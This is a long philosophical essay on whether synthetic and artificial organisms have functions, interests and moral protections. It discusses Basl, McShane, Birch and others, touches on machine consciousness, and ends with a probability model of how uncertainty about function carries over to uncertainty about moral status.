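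If we limited Prudential Functionalism, we could say that a bacterium with a broken flagellum is functioning badly but deny that this is bad for it. If we limited Moral Prudentialism, we could say that it is bad for the bacterium but deny that this gives anyone a significant reason to help. Douglas and colleagues do not choose between these changes, because either would be a large concession. The argument would no longer apply to the JCVI bacterium or any other simple organism. At most, it would give people a reason not to create higher artificial organisms, although creating a simple one might be an ominous sign that higher ones will follow.

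With either change, the technician could let her drug-delivery cell dissolve without worrying for the cell's sake. But neither change removes the doubt about the artificial chimpanzee whose maker weakened its immune system. The chimpanzee is conscious, so both premises still apply to it, and we still need to know what it means for such an animal to function well. To remove the doubt, we would have to add that a conscious being's interests depend on what it feels and wants rather than on its functions.

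### No feelings, no interests

According to Bruckner, the default view is that only sentient beings, those capable of feeling, have a good of their own. Two of its best-known defenders, Peter Singer and Joel Feinberg (writing in 1974), hold that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. Bruckner rejects this view, arguing that anything that continually produces and renews itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings has interests.

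People who hold this view need to explain why we say that acid is bad for maple trees. Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), distinguishes two explanations. Singer thinks such statements make no sense, while Feinberg thinks they are really about sentient beings, so acid is bad for the maple only because it is bad for people who want maples to flourish. Basl replies to Feinberg that weedkiller is useful to gardeners because it is bad for weeds, whereas it would be good for weeds if a plant's good were whatever suits the people around it.

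Basl admits this reply is not decisive, because the way people talk is only a starting point. Someone who agrees with Feinberg could say "bad for weeds" just means weedkiller destroys weeds. We also say salt is bad for ice, though nobody thinks ice has interests.

The chapter *Moral Status* argues for the default view on the grounds that well-being consists of enjoyment and the satisfaction of desires that matter to one's life story. It also claims that wanting something involves a tendency to feel pleased at getting it and frustrated at not getting it, so a being without feelings can't want anything. An oak can neither enjoy nor want anything, so it has no interests. The conclusion depends heavily on this theory of well-being, which people will reject if they think health is good for a living thing whether or not it feels anything.

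The same chapter explains why feeling is enough for moral status. Suppose someone beats a wild bird to death for no reason. The bird has no owner, and nobody else will ever find out and be upset, so the wrong must be to the bird itself. This case is persuasive but doesn't show that feeling is necessary. If someone secretly poured acid on a wild maple that nobody else would ever see, people would disagree about whether this wronged the tree.

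According to the chapter, there is no good reason to ignore any being's interests, and a principle against causing harm should apply to everything that people can harm. The chapter therefore excludes bacteria by denying that they have interests. This position is incompatible with Basl's view that bacteria have interests that do not matter.

### Interests without moral weight

Basl thinks maples and thermostats both have teleo-interests, because selection or design gave them ends. His 2014 paper argues that nobody needs to take a machine's interests into account. It deals separately with psychological interests, which depend on a being's mental capacities.

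Basl argues that a being must be capable of attitudes such as liking and disliking to have psychological interests, so consciousness alone would not give a machine such interests. If a being saw colours but had no feelings about them and no other mental life, showing it a red square and then leaving it in the dark would do it no harm. He says the same about a being that has the sensations we call painful but cannot mind them.

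Basl found no evidence that any computer of the time was conscious or had attitudes. His examples included chess computers, IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri. A programmer could make Siri say that it disliked something, but we would not take that as evidence that it did. Even people who thought the question was open had no idea what a computer would like, including whether it would enjoy or hate doing what its programmers designed it to do. Basl holds that people have an excuse for violating an obligation they could not possibly have known about, so he concluded that we could treat those machines as if they had no psychological interests.

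He limited this conclusion to the machines of the time. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient. The excuse weakens as people get better reasons to think that a machine has attitudes and a better idea of what they are.

Basl's argument about teleo-interests does not depend on the state of technology. He points out that people mostly use machines as their designers intended, which rarely conflicts with the machines' ends. When there is a conflict, he thinks a legitimate psychological interest always takes precedence. For example, a man who doesn't want children may have an operation that stops his reproductive system from working. To test whether numbers matter, Basl imagines biologists who grow and then destroy a million trees to learn something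 about the origins of plant life. He thinks they may do so if there are no bad side effects, even though they frustrate an enormous number of teleo-interests to satisfy their curiosity.

The example of the operation gives little support to the general claim, because both interests belong to the same man. People may usually sacrifice one of their own interests for another, but it doesn't follow that they may sacrifice someone else's. The example of the trees avoids this problem, but Basl admits that anyone who objects to destroying them will accuse him of begging the question. Moosavi adds that people do sometimes use machines for purposes their designers never intended. She also asks why even our weakest whims should take precedence over a machine's interests, if it has any.

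Even if our interests always take precedence over a tree's, the tree's interests may have some weight, and could give people a reason not to destroy trees when nobody gains by it. Basl considered this objection and replied that very few people want to destroy a million trees for no good reason, and that doing so would be wrong on many other grounds. This makes it hard to tell whether the trees' interests contribute to the wrong.

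In his 2019 book, Basl used a case that removes most of those other grounds. As Moosavi describes it, the last woman on Earth is deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. Basl thinks she has no obligation to spare them, and he concludes that their interests do not matter morally. He accepts that the interests of organisms without feelings do not matter either, because they have the same basis as the interests of artefacts. He therefore rejects the biocentrist view that all living things are morally considerable.

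Moosavi agrees that the last woman has no obligation to her artefacts. But this would also be true if artefacts had no interests, so the case cannot show that they have interests that don't count. She thinks Basl needs to explain what makes these interests insignificant.

Basl based the case on an older one, in which the last man on Earth is deciding whether to wipe out all remaining life that cannot feel. Many environmental philosophers think he should not. Someone could consistently hold that the last man should spare the forests but that the last woman may smash her toaster. They would have a reason to think that oaks differ from toasters in some way that Basl's theory does not account for.

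One explanation Basl could give is that neither an oak nor a toaster experiences what happens to it. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) defends a related claim, the higher priority principle. According to this principle, the interests of a being that consciously experiences their promotion or frustration deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. Birch doesn't explain why conscious experience should make this difference, and he allows that there may be no deeper explanation. If there is none, it may be unfair to demand one from Basl. But Birch deliberately leaves open whether the interests of beings that are not conscious count for a little or for nothing, so his principle can't show that they count for nothing.

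### The biocentrists' reply

Biocentrists think that sentientists have picked the wrong feature. In his 1978 paper, Kenneth Goodpaster suggested that the capacity to feel evolved because it helps living things anticipate and avoid threats to their lives. Pain, for example, makes a deer pull away from a fire. If feeling exists to keep living things alive, it may be a mistake to treat feeling, rather than life, as what matters. Goodpaster did not claim that this proved his view. Moosavi also quotes him as saying that plants obviously tend to maintain and heal themselves, which he thought made it hard to deny that they have interests.

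Goodpaster's suggestion about the purpose of feeling is hard to apply to artificial organisms. Suppose engineers build an animal whose pain does nothing to help it survive, because they copied the part of the brain that produces pain without considering whether it would protect the animal. The pain would be just as bad for the animal. Feeling may therefore matter in its own right, even if it evolved because it helped organisms to survive.

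Paul Taylor's 1986 book *Respect for Nature* describes every organism as a goal-directed centre of life that pursues its own good. The teaching notes *Paul Taylor* explain that we can adopt an organism's "point of view" by judging events as good or bad according to whether they benefit or harm it. In this sense, we can consider a drought from an oak's point of view even though the oak has no thoughts about it. When *Moral Status* objects that only a conscious being has a point of view, it means one that the individual itself has. We can adopt Taylor's kind on the oak's behalf only if we already accept that drought harms the oak.

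Goodpaster could answer the bacteria objection with his distinction between considerability and significance. A bacterium's interests may count for something but so little that a mild infection is reason enough to kill it. He also thought people could accept in principle that all living things deserve consideration, yet be unable to act on this in every case because they have to eat. Our everyday treatment of bacteria is good evidence that we give their interests very little weight, but weaker evidence that we are right to give them none.

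Even very small weights add up when the numbers are large, as with the trillions of bacteria in a human gut. Birch distinguishes two ways conscious interests might come first. They might have greater numerical weight, so that the interests of enough bacteria could outweigh one person's sore throat, or absolute priority, so that no number of bacteria could. A biocentrist who chooses absolute priority avoids absurd results, but bacteria will then hardly ever affect what anyone should do. Basl argues that whenever someone asks how to settle a conflict between teleo-interests, some psychological interest will almost always be at stake too.

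Taylor cannot say that bacteria matter less than people do, because on his view all organisms have equal inherent worth, as the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain. Gene Spitler objected that this would make killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing humans, and Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) that his outlook was still reasonable. His 1986 book gives rules for resolving conflicts instead of ranking organisms. One rule allows people to destroy organisms that endanger them. It permits taking antibiotics for a dangerous infection, but not scrubbing harmless bacteria off a kitchen table.

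If either biocentrist is right, the technician who is unsure whether dissolving is bad for her cell should also be unsure what she owes it. On Goodpaster's view, she may not owe it much either way. A mistake would be more serious on Taylor's view, because the cell's worth would be equal to her own.

### The swamp person

If moral protections depend on a being's mind, it shouldn't matter whether the being evolved. Douglas and colleagues support this with the example of a swamp person, who is like anyone else except that she formed by chance. They very much doubt that discovering a friend was a swamp person would change your mind about her interests or how people should treat her.

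They say the same about someone who grows from a human embryo that synthetic biologists have built from scratch. This person would have the same rights as anyone else. Basl makes a similar point about intelligent aliens. They would not belong to our species, but we have no trouble thinking that aliens otherwise like us would matter as much as we do.

These cases show that a person can have full moral protection without an evolutionary past. They are weaker evidence that an evolutionary past never gives anything interests. The swamp person can think, make plans and suffer, so we might never notice if she lacked a few interests that depend on ancestry. Varner could say that she has all the interests that come from her desires and lacks only biological interests.

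A swamp oak would better test whether ancestry can matter apart from the mind. Sentientists would deny that it has interests, as they do for any oak. Holm would treat it like an ordinary oak, while Varner and Basl would not. People's intuitions about it are likely to be much weaker than their intuitions about a friend, so this case will not settle the matter as easily.

Origin can also matter again if moral protection depends on species. Douglas and colleagues say that people typically attribute moral status to beings because of the mental capacities that they "or normal members of their species possess". The reference to normal members could protect a baby born without most of her brain, who will never be conscious. But if a baby with the same condition developed from a built embryo, and belonging to a species requires descent from its earlier members, it would be unclear whether she belonged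 to any species, and so whether the rule protected her. Doubt about how she should have developed would then become doubt about what people owe her.

*Moral Status* avoids this difficulty by rejecting protection based on species. Biologically, humans are just a group of animals with a particular evolutionary lineage. Every human is also a primate, a mammal and an animal, and *Moral Status* argues that it is arbitrary to give moral importance to the species rather than to one of these larger groups. It therefore finds it highly doubtful that a baby who can never be conscious has moral status. Many people will find this hard to accept, but it at least gives the same answer for both babies.

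### Evidence of a mind

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, points out that if sentience determines who deserves moral concern, it is important to work out who is sentient. This could be hard to determine for some artificial organisms, even if their origins do not directly affect how people should treat them.

Basl says we have three kinds of evidence that other people and animals have minds: they share ancestors with us, their bodies resemble ours, and they behave as we do. *Moral Status* gives examples of the last two. When researchers apply an irritating chemical to a fish's lips, the fish behaves as though it is in pain, but less so after a dose of morphine. Benzodiazepines act on human anxiety, and many other vertebrates have brain receptors for them, which is some evidence that these animals can be anxious too.

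The artificial chimpanzee shares no ancestors with us, but this should make little difference. Ancestry is good evidence of a mind mainly because related animals tend to have similar brains, and scientists could examine this chimpanzee's brain directly. They would find the same structures as in a wild chimpanzee's brain, and they would see the same behavior.

It would be much harder to tell whether an animal of a completely new design could feel anything. Biologists might not recognise any part of its nervous system and would then have to rely on its behaviour. Flinching is good evidence of pain in a wild animal, partly because nobody designed the animal to impress observers. But an engineer might have designed a new animal to flinch without feeling anything, just as a programmer could make Siri complain. Its history would then be evidence about its mind, and the engineer's records might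 be very helpful.

Doubt about function could also weaken the evidence of an organism's mental states. *Moral Status* counts facts about evolution and function as part of that evidence. We might argue, for example, that fish feel pain partly because pain would have helped their ancestors avoid injury. Nobody could argue this way about the first animal of a new design, because it did not evolve. People might therefore be less sure of its moral protections, even though those protections depended entirely on its mind.

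### The other sense of "functional"

Some doubts about consciousness might remain even if scientists knew everything about how an animal works. Birch describes an experiment in which Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the injured spot, but stopped when she gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid one where they had received the acid. This suggests that something in the octopus represents the injury as bad, but leaves open whether the octopus consciously feels it.

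In humans, Birch says, conscious experience goes together with two physical properties. The first, F, is a high-level functional property. It might consist in information entering a "global workspace", where many mental processes can use it. The second, N, is the mechanism of nerve cells that produces F in the human brain. N probably involves the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved after mammals had separated from other animals. Birds, fish and octopuses are therefore unlikely to have N. But they may well have F, and future robots may too.

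Birch uses "functional" in the sense of the functionalist theory of mind. F concerns what a state does in relation to other states, not what it was selected or designed to do. A swamp person would have F as soon as her brain worked like ours, although none of her parts would have a selected effect. A biologist could know that an animal has F without knowing whether the animal is functioning well. The doubt Birch describes is therefore not the functional uncertainty that Douglas and colleagues discuss.

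Birch's argument applies to type-B materialism, the view that conscious experiences are physical, but that our concepts of them differ so much from physical concepts that we can't see the connection just by thinking about it. We get our concept of consciousness by attending to our own experiences and thinking of them as "that sort of thing". Every experience we use as an example has both F and N. Birch follows the philosopher David Papineau in concluding that, if type-B materialism is true, nothing makes the concept refer to one rather than the other.

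Birch illustrates the problem with a comparison from Peter Carruthers. Suppose someone describes certain places as "that sort of neighbourhood", and all of them are well off and have few guns. We could find out what she means by taking her to a well-off neighbourhood abroad where many people own guns and seeing whether she uses the phrase there. Carruthers thinks we can't do anything similar with consciousness, because nobody can have an octopus's experience and then judge whether it belongs with their own.

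Nicholas Shea's suggested answer is that a concept refers to whatever explains why our predictions with it succeed. For example, we expect to remember what we consciously see, and we usually do. Birch replies that psychologists could explain this by F and neuroscientists equally well by N, so the prediction's success does not favour either.

If Birch is right, there is no fact about whether an octopus with F but not N is conscious, so more experiments could not settle the question. It would also be indeterminate whether the octopus's interests deserve the higher priority that conscious beings' interests have. An artificial chimpanzee with an exact copy of a chimpanzee's brain would have both F and N, so it would not raise this problem. An artificial animal whose nervous system achieves F in a new way would be in the same position as the octopus. The problem comes from how the animal's brain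 works, and it also arises for many evolved animals.

People would still have to decide how to treat such animals, and Birch considers four rules. The first allows people to treat the animals either as conscious or as not conscious, as long as they do so consistently. The second requires people to treat the animals exactly as if they were conscious whenever the animals might suffer. The third also requires people to treat them as conscious, but always puts definitely conscious animals first. The fourth gives definitely conscious animals greater weight without always putting them first.

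Birch finds all of these rules troubling. Under the second, someone who could save only one animal from torture would have no reason to choose one that is definitely conscious over one that is not definitely conscious. He objects to the others by imagining a species of bird that evolves the ability to think about ethics. The birds would base their idea of consciousness on brains that have F but not N, and could use the same rules to give humans lower priority. Birch thinks we should be uneasy about rules that could justify treating us this way. He doesn't take this as evidence that type-B materialism is false, since a view can be true and still have unwelcome results.

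The first rule would let the maker of a new kind of animal choose whether to treat it as conscious, but the choice would affect how she had to treat other species. If she treated it as unconscious because it lacked N, she would have to treat birds and octopuses, which also lack N, the same way.

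## Whether functioning as selected or designed is good for the organism

Even if drought is bad for oaks whether or not they feel anything, it doesn't follow that drought is bad for them because it makes them function badly. Prudential Functionalism makes this further claim, and how plausible it is depends on where the standard of good functioning comes from. McShane doesn't challenge the selected-effect account as a theory of function, but she argues that it is a bad theory of interests, because a part can do exactly what selection or a designer chose it to do without benefiting the organism.

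### Stomata in a dry climate

McShane imagines a plant whose ancestors lived somewhere warm and moist, where losing a lot of water kept them cool and they rarely ran short. Natural selection therefore favoured stomata (leaf pores) that let water vapour out quickly. Then the climate becomes cool and dry. The stomata still perform their function of letting water out quickly, but now the plant dries out.

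This is a problem for Varner and Basl, who both think natural selection gives organisms interests. Holm's view avoids the problem because it bases interests on self-maintenance, and a plant that dries out cannot maintain itself.

Varner or Basl could say that the plant benefits only from being *able* to lose water quickly, whether or not it does so. McShane replies that this ability is useless to a plant in a cool, dry place and probably takes resources to maintain. She assumes that dying is bad for a plant. Denying this by insisting that a plant's good just is doing what helped its ancestors would beg the question. We have to test a theory of interests against some judgements about what is good or bad for things, and she thinks the judgement that dying is bad for a plant is one of the least controversial.

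Human bodies also have parts that selection favoured for reasons that no longer apply. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the appendix, which evolved because it housed bacteria that could break down cellulose. People no longer need to digest cellulose, but if selection in the distant past gave us interests, we would still have an interest in an appendix that housed these bacteria. Counting only recent selection would avoid that result, but a plant whose climate changed last year would still have an interest in functioning in ways that suited its old climate.

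New traits cause the opposite problem. Suppose a random mutation gives one plant stomata that close in dry air. Closing may save the plant's life, but it is not a selected function of these stomata, because selection has not yet had a chance to favour it. McShane concludes that the past matters to function in a way that it doesn't matter to interests. Biologists look to the past to explain why a trait exists, but whether something benefits a plant seems to depend on what happens to the plant now and later.

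### Nested functions

Basl replies to the stomata case that a part can have several functions, one inside another. He takes this idea from Goode and Griffiths's *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* (1995).

*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) explains that their target was an argument about frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past, and where frogs evolved, these things were usually flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's mental state represents a dark spot, a fly or food. Some tried to settle this by asking what would have happened if dark spots had not usually been flies. They concluded that the state represents a fly, because the mechanism would not have evolved in that case.

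Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning proves too much. The mechanism would also not have evolved if catching flies had not increased frogs' fitness, so by the same test the frog represents only "something that increases fitness", as does every other animal whose mental states evolved. Artiga thinks they misidentified the argument's mistake. But Basl needs only their idea that a general description of what selection favoured need not replace a more specific one.

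The stomata's function is to let water out quickly, but it is also to let water out at a rate that suits the surroundings, and to help the plant survive and reproduce. McShane sets out two ways to combine these descriptions:

- The stomata's function is to help the plant survive and reproduce by losing water at a suitable rate, which they do by losing it quickly.
- The stomata's function is to lose water quickly, but only where that rate suits the surroundings and helps the plant survive and reproduce.

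In the dry climate, the stomata cannot do what the first description requires, because losing water quickly is no longer suitable. On the second, losing water quickly is no longer their function. Either way, it does not benefit the plant.

Basl left open which description of a part's function should take priority. McShane thinks a theory of interests has to put the most general one first, because otherwise a plant could have an interest in something that kills it. Biologists have good reason to be more specific. If they described every part only as helping the organism survive and reproduce, a tree's roots and leaves would have the same function, and the description wouldn't explain how either works. But someone who wants to know what is good for the tree may not need that detail.

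McShane also argues that nesting cannot help with the new mutation. Selection has not favoured the mutant stomata's closing under any description, so closing still cannot be one of the plant's interests.

This is a good objection to combining Evolutionary Teleology with Prudential Functionalism. If functioning well means having the traits that selection favoured, the mutant functions worse than its neighbours, even if it is the only one to survive the summer.

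The objection is less convincing against Basl, who defines a plant's good by its ends. If survival is one of those ends, closing the stomata is good for the plant because it promotes survival, even though selection has never favoured closing. *The Etiological Account of Teleological Welfare*, a chapter of his 2019 book, argues for defining welfare by ends rather than functions, a choice that matters in the case of the mutation.

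However, on this answer the plant's more specific functions barely matter to what is good for it. We would judge whether a trait is good for the plant by whether it helps the plant survive, much as Holm does. The plant's ancestry would matter only for showing that survival is one of its ends. If a built cell had the same trait and it helped the cell survive, but the cell had no history of selection or design, Basl would have to say that the trait did not benefit the cell. It is hard to believe that ancestors make this difference when they contributed nothing to the trait in either case.

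### Survival against seed

In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed the propensity account of function. It defines a part's function as whatever the part does that increases the organism's propensity to survive and reproduce, regardless of the part's history. On this account, the mutant stomata would have the function of closing as soon as closing became useful. A newly built cell could also have functions from its first minute, so its lack of ancestors would not by itself make its functional status uncertain.

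Bigelow and Pargetter's account still depends on history, though. Whether a part helps an organism survive depends on where the organism lives, and they specify its "natural habitat", which they identify by its recent history. The old stomata would therefore still be functioning well, since they would help the plant in the climate it has just lost. McShane thinks that when we assess an organism's interests, we should instead consider the environment it is in now and will be in later. This change is especially useful for a laboratory cell, which has no natural habitat.

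McShane raises another objection, which applies to both the propensity account and the selected-effect account. Suppose a plant responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds instead of maintaining itself. It dies, but it leaves more offspring than it otherwise would have. Both accounts can count this as good functioning, because both are about fitness, which includes reproduction. McShane calls the plant's response self-sacrifice. If an organism can give up some of its own welfare to reproduce more, its welfare can't simply be its reproductive success. Holm and the philosopher John Nolt avoid the problem by leaving reproduction out of an organism's welfare.

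McShane thinks reproduction matters to an organism's welfare only if it affects the organism's own survival, but the drought case doesn't show this. Someone who counts both survival and reproduction as parts of welfare can explain the case equally well. Producing seeds might be good for the plant in one way even if the harm of dying is greater, just as a violinist who gives up sleep to practise may be giving up one thing that is good for her to get another.

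Survival and reproduction are also hard to separate in the organisms that synthetic biologists are most likely to build. When a bacterium divides, it may be unclear whether the original cell survives. If the cell doesn't survive, and survival is its only interest, then dividing is bad for it, and a technician who stopped it from dividing would be protecting its interests.

### The exploding car and the oncomouse

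McShane uses a car to test the claim that a designer's purposes can determine what is good for the thing designed. In her example, she designs a car with a button that makes it explode after a delay that gives her time to escape. Because the button is there to cause the explosion, Basl's theory implies that the explosion achieves one of the car's ends and is good for the car, even though exploding is bad for a car if anything is.

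We can see her point without believing that cars have a welfare. People can design something to harm it, but on Basl's theory they can't succeed, because whatever they intend for a thing becomes good for it.

McShane adds that changing the theory of design would not solve the problem. Suppose a feature's function is whatever leads people to make more cars with that feature. If self-destruct buttons became popular, the button's function would be to blow up the car, but blowing up would still not be good for the car.

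Basl could answer that the car has other ends, such as carrying people, and that the explosion frustrates those. The explosion would then be good for the car in one way and bad for it in several others. This is less strange, but McShane objects that the explosion doesn't benefit the car in any way. Nesting doesn't help either, because rapid water loss helped the plant's ancestors survive, whereas the button serves only the designer's plans.

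Holm's oncomouse, a real animal with a cancer-causing gene, raises the same problem. In *Ontology and teleofunctions*, DeLancey (2006) defends an alternative to the selected-effect account, on which a structure has a function because it plays a certain kind of role in a complex system. He has also used the oncomouse to argue against Varner. If interests come from selection, he argues, animals with terrible defects can have an interest in keeping them. If we judge the gene instead by what it does in the living mouse, we have no reason to count causing tumours as good for the mouse, because they damage the rest of its body.

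Varner's theory avoids this objection only if breeding does not count as natural selection, and Kingma thinks breeding does count. Laboratories keep breeding oncomice because the mice get cancer, just as farmers keep breeding Holsteins because they give a lot of milk. Someone who accepts Kingma's view of function therefore has a strong reason not to infer interests directly from functions.

The practical difference is small for Basl because mice can suffer and he gives psychological interests priority over teleo-interests. He can therefore agree that cancer is bad for the mouse overall. But he still has to say that getting cancer is good for it in one respect, and few people would accept even that.

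### Xenophobia and brain death

Douglas and colleagues test the link between function and interests with two human cases. They suggest that one function of the human brain may be to make people hostile to outsiders. Such hostility is common in many cultures, and selection probably favoured it when human groups competed intensely for resources. If the brain does have this function, Evolutionary Teleology and Prudential Functionalism imply that people have an interest in being xenophobic. Moral Prudentialism then implies that others have a moral reason to protect that xenophobia.

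The evolutionary claim is open to doubt, because selection might have favoured loyalty to one's own group, with hostility to others as a side effect. But the objection doesn't depend on this example, because it would be very surprising if selection had never favoured a trait we now think people would be better off without. Appealing to cultural instead of genetic selection doesn't solve the problem either. *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?* argues that combining the natural-goodness view with selected-effect functions leads to implausible moral judgements even if the selection is cultural.

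A defender could treat hostility to outsiders the same way as the stomata. If its wider function was to help people survive conflict between groups, it does not help someone who now lives peacefully among strangers. This reply works only where hostility is no longer useful. In a violent neighbourhood, distrusting everyone from the next street might keep a person alive, and the defender would then have to say that the distrust was good for that person.

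That may not be absurd. A thief can benefit from being good at stealing, and we don't conclude that anyone has a moral reason to help him improve. So xenophobia is at least as much a problem for Moral Prudentialism, which could exclude interests that people can satisfy only by wronging others. A defender could also say the moral reason exists but the harm to outsiders easily outweighs it. Many people will still think there was never any reason to preserve the hostility.

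The second case tests Prudential Functionalism more directly. A brain-dead man is on life support, which he had earlier said he did not want. The machines preserve some of the functions that selection gave his body, so on this view, keeping him on them seems to serve an interest of his. Douglas and colleagues think most people would find it hard to accept that he has any interest in continued existence, unless he had wanted doctors to maintain him in this state.

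They present this as an objection to the version of the argument that covers only "higher organisms", such as conscious ones. But the man is no longer conscious, so if the restriction applies to individuals, the argument doesn't cover him. The objection works only if he still counts as a higher organism because of the kind of organism he is, or was.

The force of the case also depends on what people already think about plants. Someone who believes that water is good for an oak could say that a blood supply is good for the man's body in the same modest sense, and that his earlier refusal matters far more. Anyone who finds this ridiculous should ask why the oak is different. The case is also awkward for Holm. If the man's heart and kidneys still help keep his body going, his body may maintain itself enough to have interests under Holm's definition, even though nobody selected or designed anything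 to get that result.

### One interest among several

Since Prudential Functionalism allows for other interests, a defender can say that the dry plant has an interest in its stomata working as selection shaped them and a much stronger interest in staying alive. The oncomouse could have an interest in not suffering that outweighs any interest in developing the tumours it was designed to develop, and the brain-dead man could have an interest in doctors respecting his wishes.

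This explains why functioning well is sometimes not best for an organism overall. It doesn't show that functioning well is good for the organism at all, and McShane denies that it is. To test her claim, we need a case where functioning well makes no other difference to the organism's life. Imagine two people with equally long, healthy and happy lives, who differ only in that one has an appendix that can still break down cellulose, though she never eats anything that makes this useful. If performing selected functions is good for people in itself, her life goes slightly better than the other person's, but it is hard to see how.

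Some other standards of functioning do better on this test. On the organisational account, parts that function well help keep the body alive, and most people think staying alive is usually good for us. But they may think so only because being alive lets us do and enjoy things, in which case functioning well would be useful but not good in itself.

McShane accepts that performing selected functions and being well off can go together when conditions are favourable. Prudential Functionalism might therefore be true as a rule of thumb. For example, we can usually tell that something is wrong with a wolf by noticing that its heart isn't pumping properly. But to use the rule, we have to know when conditions are favourable, and that requires some idea of what is good for the wolf apart from its functions.

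### Five claims, at least one of them false

If selection is a poor guide to interests, McShane thinks that people who attribute interests to organisms without feelings must give up at least one of these claims:

1. The selected-effect account is the best account of function.
2. The kind of organisation that matters for interests is having parts with functions.
3. Having a good of one's own is a matter of being organised towards ends.
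4. Things with biological interests differ from other things in having a good of their own.
5. Biological interests exist.

She lists them from the smallest change to the biggest and does not say which one to drop. Each choice affects the argument from uncertain function to uncertain moral protections differently.

Giving up the first claim means giving up Evolutionary Teleology, but it leaves room for Prudential Functionalism if another account of function fits it better. Cummins's account doesn't, because it can count both carrying water up a tree and helping to make woodworkers rich as functions of xylem, the tree's water-carrying tissue. If the tree's good consisted in its parts performing their functions, the tree would be better off for making woodworkers richer. The propensity account fits better, though anyone who uses it still has to decide what to say about reproduction.

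Holm gives up the second claim. Prudential Functionalism could still be roughly true on a theory like his, since whatever sustains an organism would usually involve its parts functioning well. But functions would no longer be the source of the organism's interests, so doubt about what a part is for need not create doubt about what is good for the organism.

The third claim came from a search for something that plants share with people but not with rocks. People have aims and plants have functions, so philosophers focused on ends when they tried to show that plants have interests. McShane points out that a different similarity might matter instead, although she knows of no biocentrist who has looked for one. If we give up the third claim, doubt about what an organism's parts are for gives us no reason to doubt that it has interests. We would still be unsure about the interests of artificial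 organisms, but equally unsure about those of wild ones, because nobody has said what the relevant similarity is.

Philosophers introduced the fourth claim to exclude cars, whose good seems to depend entirely on what people want from them. McShane finds it hard to say what "a good of its own" requires. It can't mean that nobody else shares the good, since people share interests, or that nobody else caused the thing to have it, since every organism has ancestors. One possible test is to imagine everyone and everything else gone, along with their interests, and ask whether anything would still be good for the thing. Many organisms depend so much on others that they, like cars, might fail this test.

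If we dropped the requirement, a built cell could have interests that depend entirely on its makers. We could then often learn its interests from the makers' plans, but we would again have to explain why exploding is not in the car's interests. Dropping the requirement would also weaken the argument, made by Tom Regan and other defenders of animal rights, that we must consider each animal separately because it has a good of its own, which is not just part of the good of its species or its owner.

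Giving up the fifth claim means accepting that nothing is good or bad for an oak. Many everyday remarks about plants would then be false or metaphorical. McShane suggests that people might make them because of a bias towards seeing intentions where there are none. A plant growing towards the light, for example, looks as though it is trying to achieve something. Dunnington explains that someone should give up the fifth claim, and biocentrism with it, if they reject Basl's theory but agree with him that no other theory can explain the welfare of organisms without feelings. Such a person could stop worrying about what a bacterium's parts are for, at least for the bacterium's sake. The chimpanzee with pneumonia would still have an interest in treatment, because it suffers.

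## How much doubt passes from one link to the next

A person can be partly persuaded by each step from functions to protections. A technician might have no idea whether her built cell has functions, think it probably has no interests if it has no functions, and be almost sure that a cell's interests would give her no reason to do anything. Douglas and colleagues describe how functional uncertainty could become moral uncertainty, but they don't try to measure how much of it carries over at each step. The simplified model below uses illustrative probabilities to estimate this roughly.

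### The two steps as probabilities

Let F be the claim that an organism has functions, I the claim that it has interests, and M the claim that it has moral protections. P(F) is someone's confidence in F, from 0 to 1, so doubt is greatest at 0.5. P(I | F) is how confident she would be that the organism has interests if she learned that it has functions.

An organism could have interests along with functions, or interests without them. Her confidence that it has interests adds up the two possibilities:

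P(I) = P(F) × P(I | F) + P(not F) × P(I | not F)

The formula for protections has the same form:

P(M) = P(I) × P(M | I) + P(not I) × P(M | not I)

We also assume that an organism's functions matter to its protections only through its interests. If someone already knows whether the organism has interests, learning about its functions should not change how confident they are that it has protections.

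Since P(not F) is 1 − P(F), we can rewrite the first formula as:

P(I) = P(I | not F) + P(F) × [P(I | F) − P(I | not F)]

If P(F) goes up by some amount, P(I) therefore changes by that amount times the bracket. Rewriting the formula for P(M) in the same way and combining the two gives:

change in P(M) = change in P(F) × [P(I | F) − P(I | not F)] × [P(M | I) − P(M | not I)]

Each bracket measures how much difference one step makes. Neither bracket can be larger than 1, so a change can shrink along the chain but cannot grow. If either bracket is zero, a change in P(F) has no effect at the end of the chain. The result also holds only if the conditional probabilities stay the same when P(F) changes. If the technician learned that her cell could feel pain, she would have to revise those probabilities too.

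By definition, a moral protection comes from an organism's interests, so P(M | not I) is 0 and the last bracket is P(M | I). Someone certain of Moral Prudentialism sets P(M | I) at 1, and someone certain of Prudential Functionalism sets P(I | F) at 1. But neither premise determines P(I | not F), because both allow other kinds of interest. Doubt about function passes along the chain undiminished only if P(I | not F) is 0, meaning that functions are the only source of interests.

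The formulas also work if functions are only evidence of interests, as Moosavi thinks, because P(I | F) is still higher than P(I | not F). The difference shrinks as other evidence comes in.

### A bacterium and a chimpanzee

Suppose someone is completely unsure whether a built bacterium has functions, so P(F) is 0.5. She thinks it very probably has interests if it has functions and probably has none if it doesn't, so she sets P(I | F) at 0.8 and P(I | not F) at 0.2. She doubts that a bacterium's interests matter morally, and sets P(M | I) at 0.1. Then:

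P(I) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

P(M) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

She is as unsure as she can be about the bacterium's functions and interests, but she is 95% confident that it has no moral protections. The brackets are 0.6 and 0.1, and their product is 0.06. Learning for certain that the bacterium had functions would raise P(M) only to 0.08, and learning that it had none would lower P(M) to 0.02.

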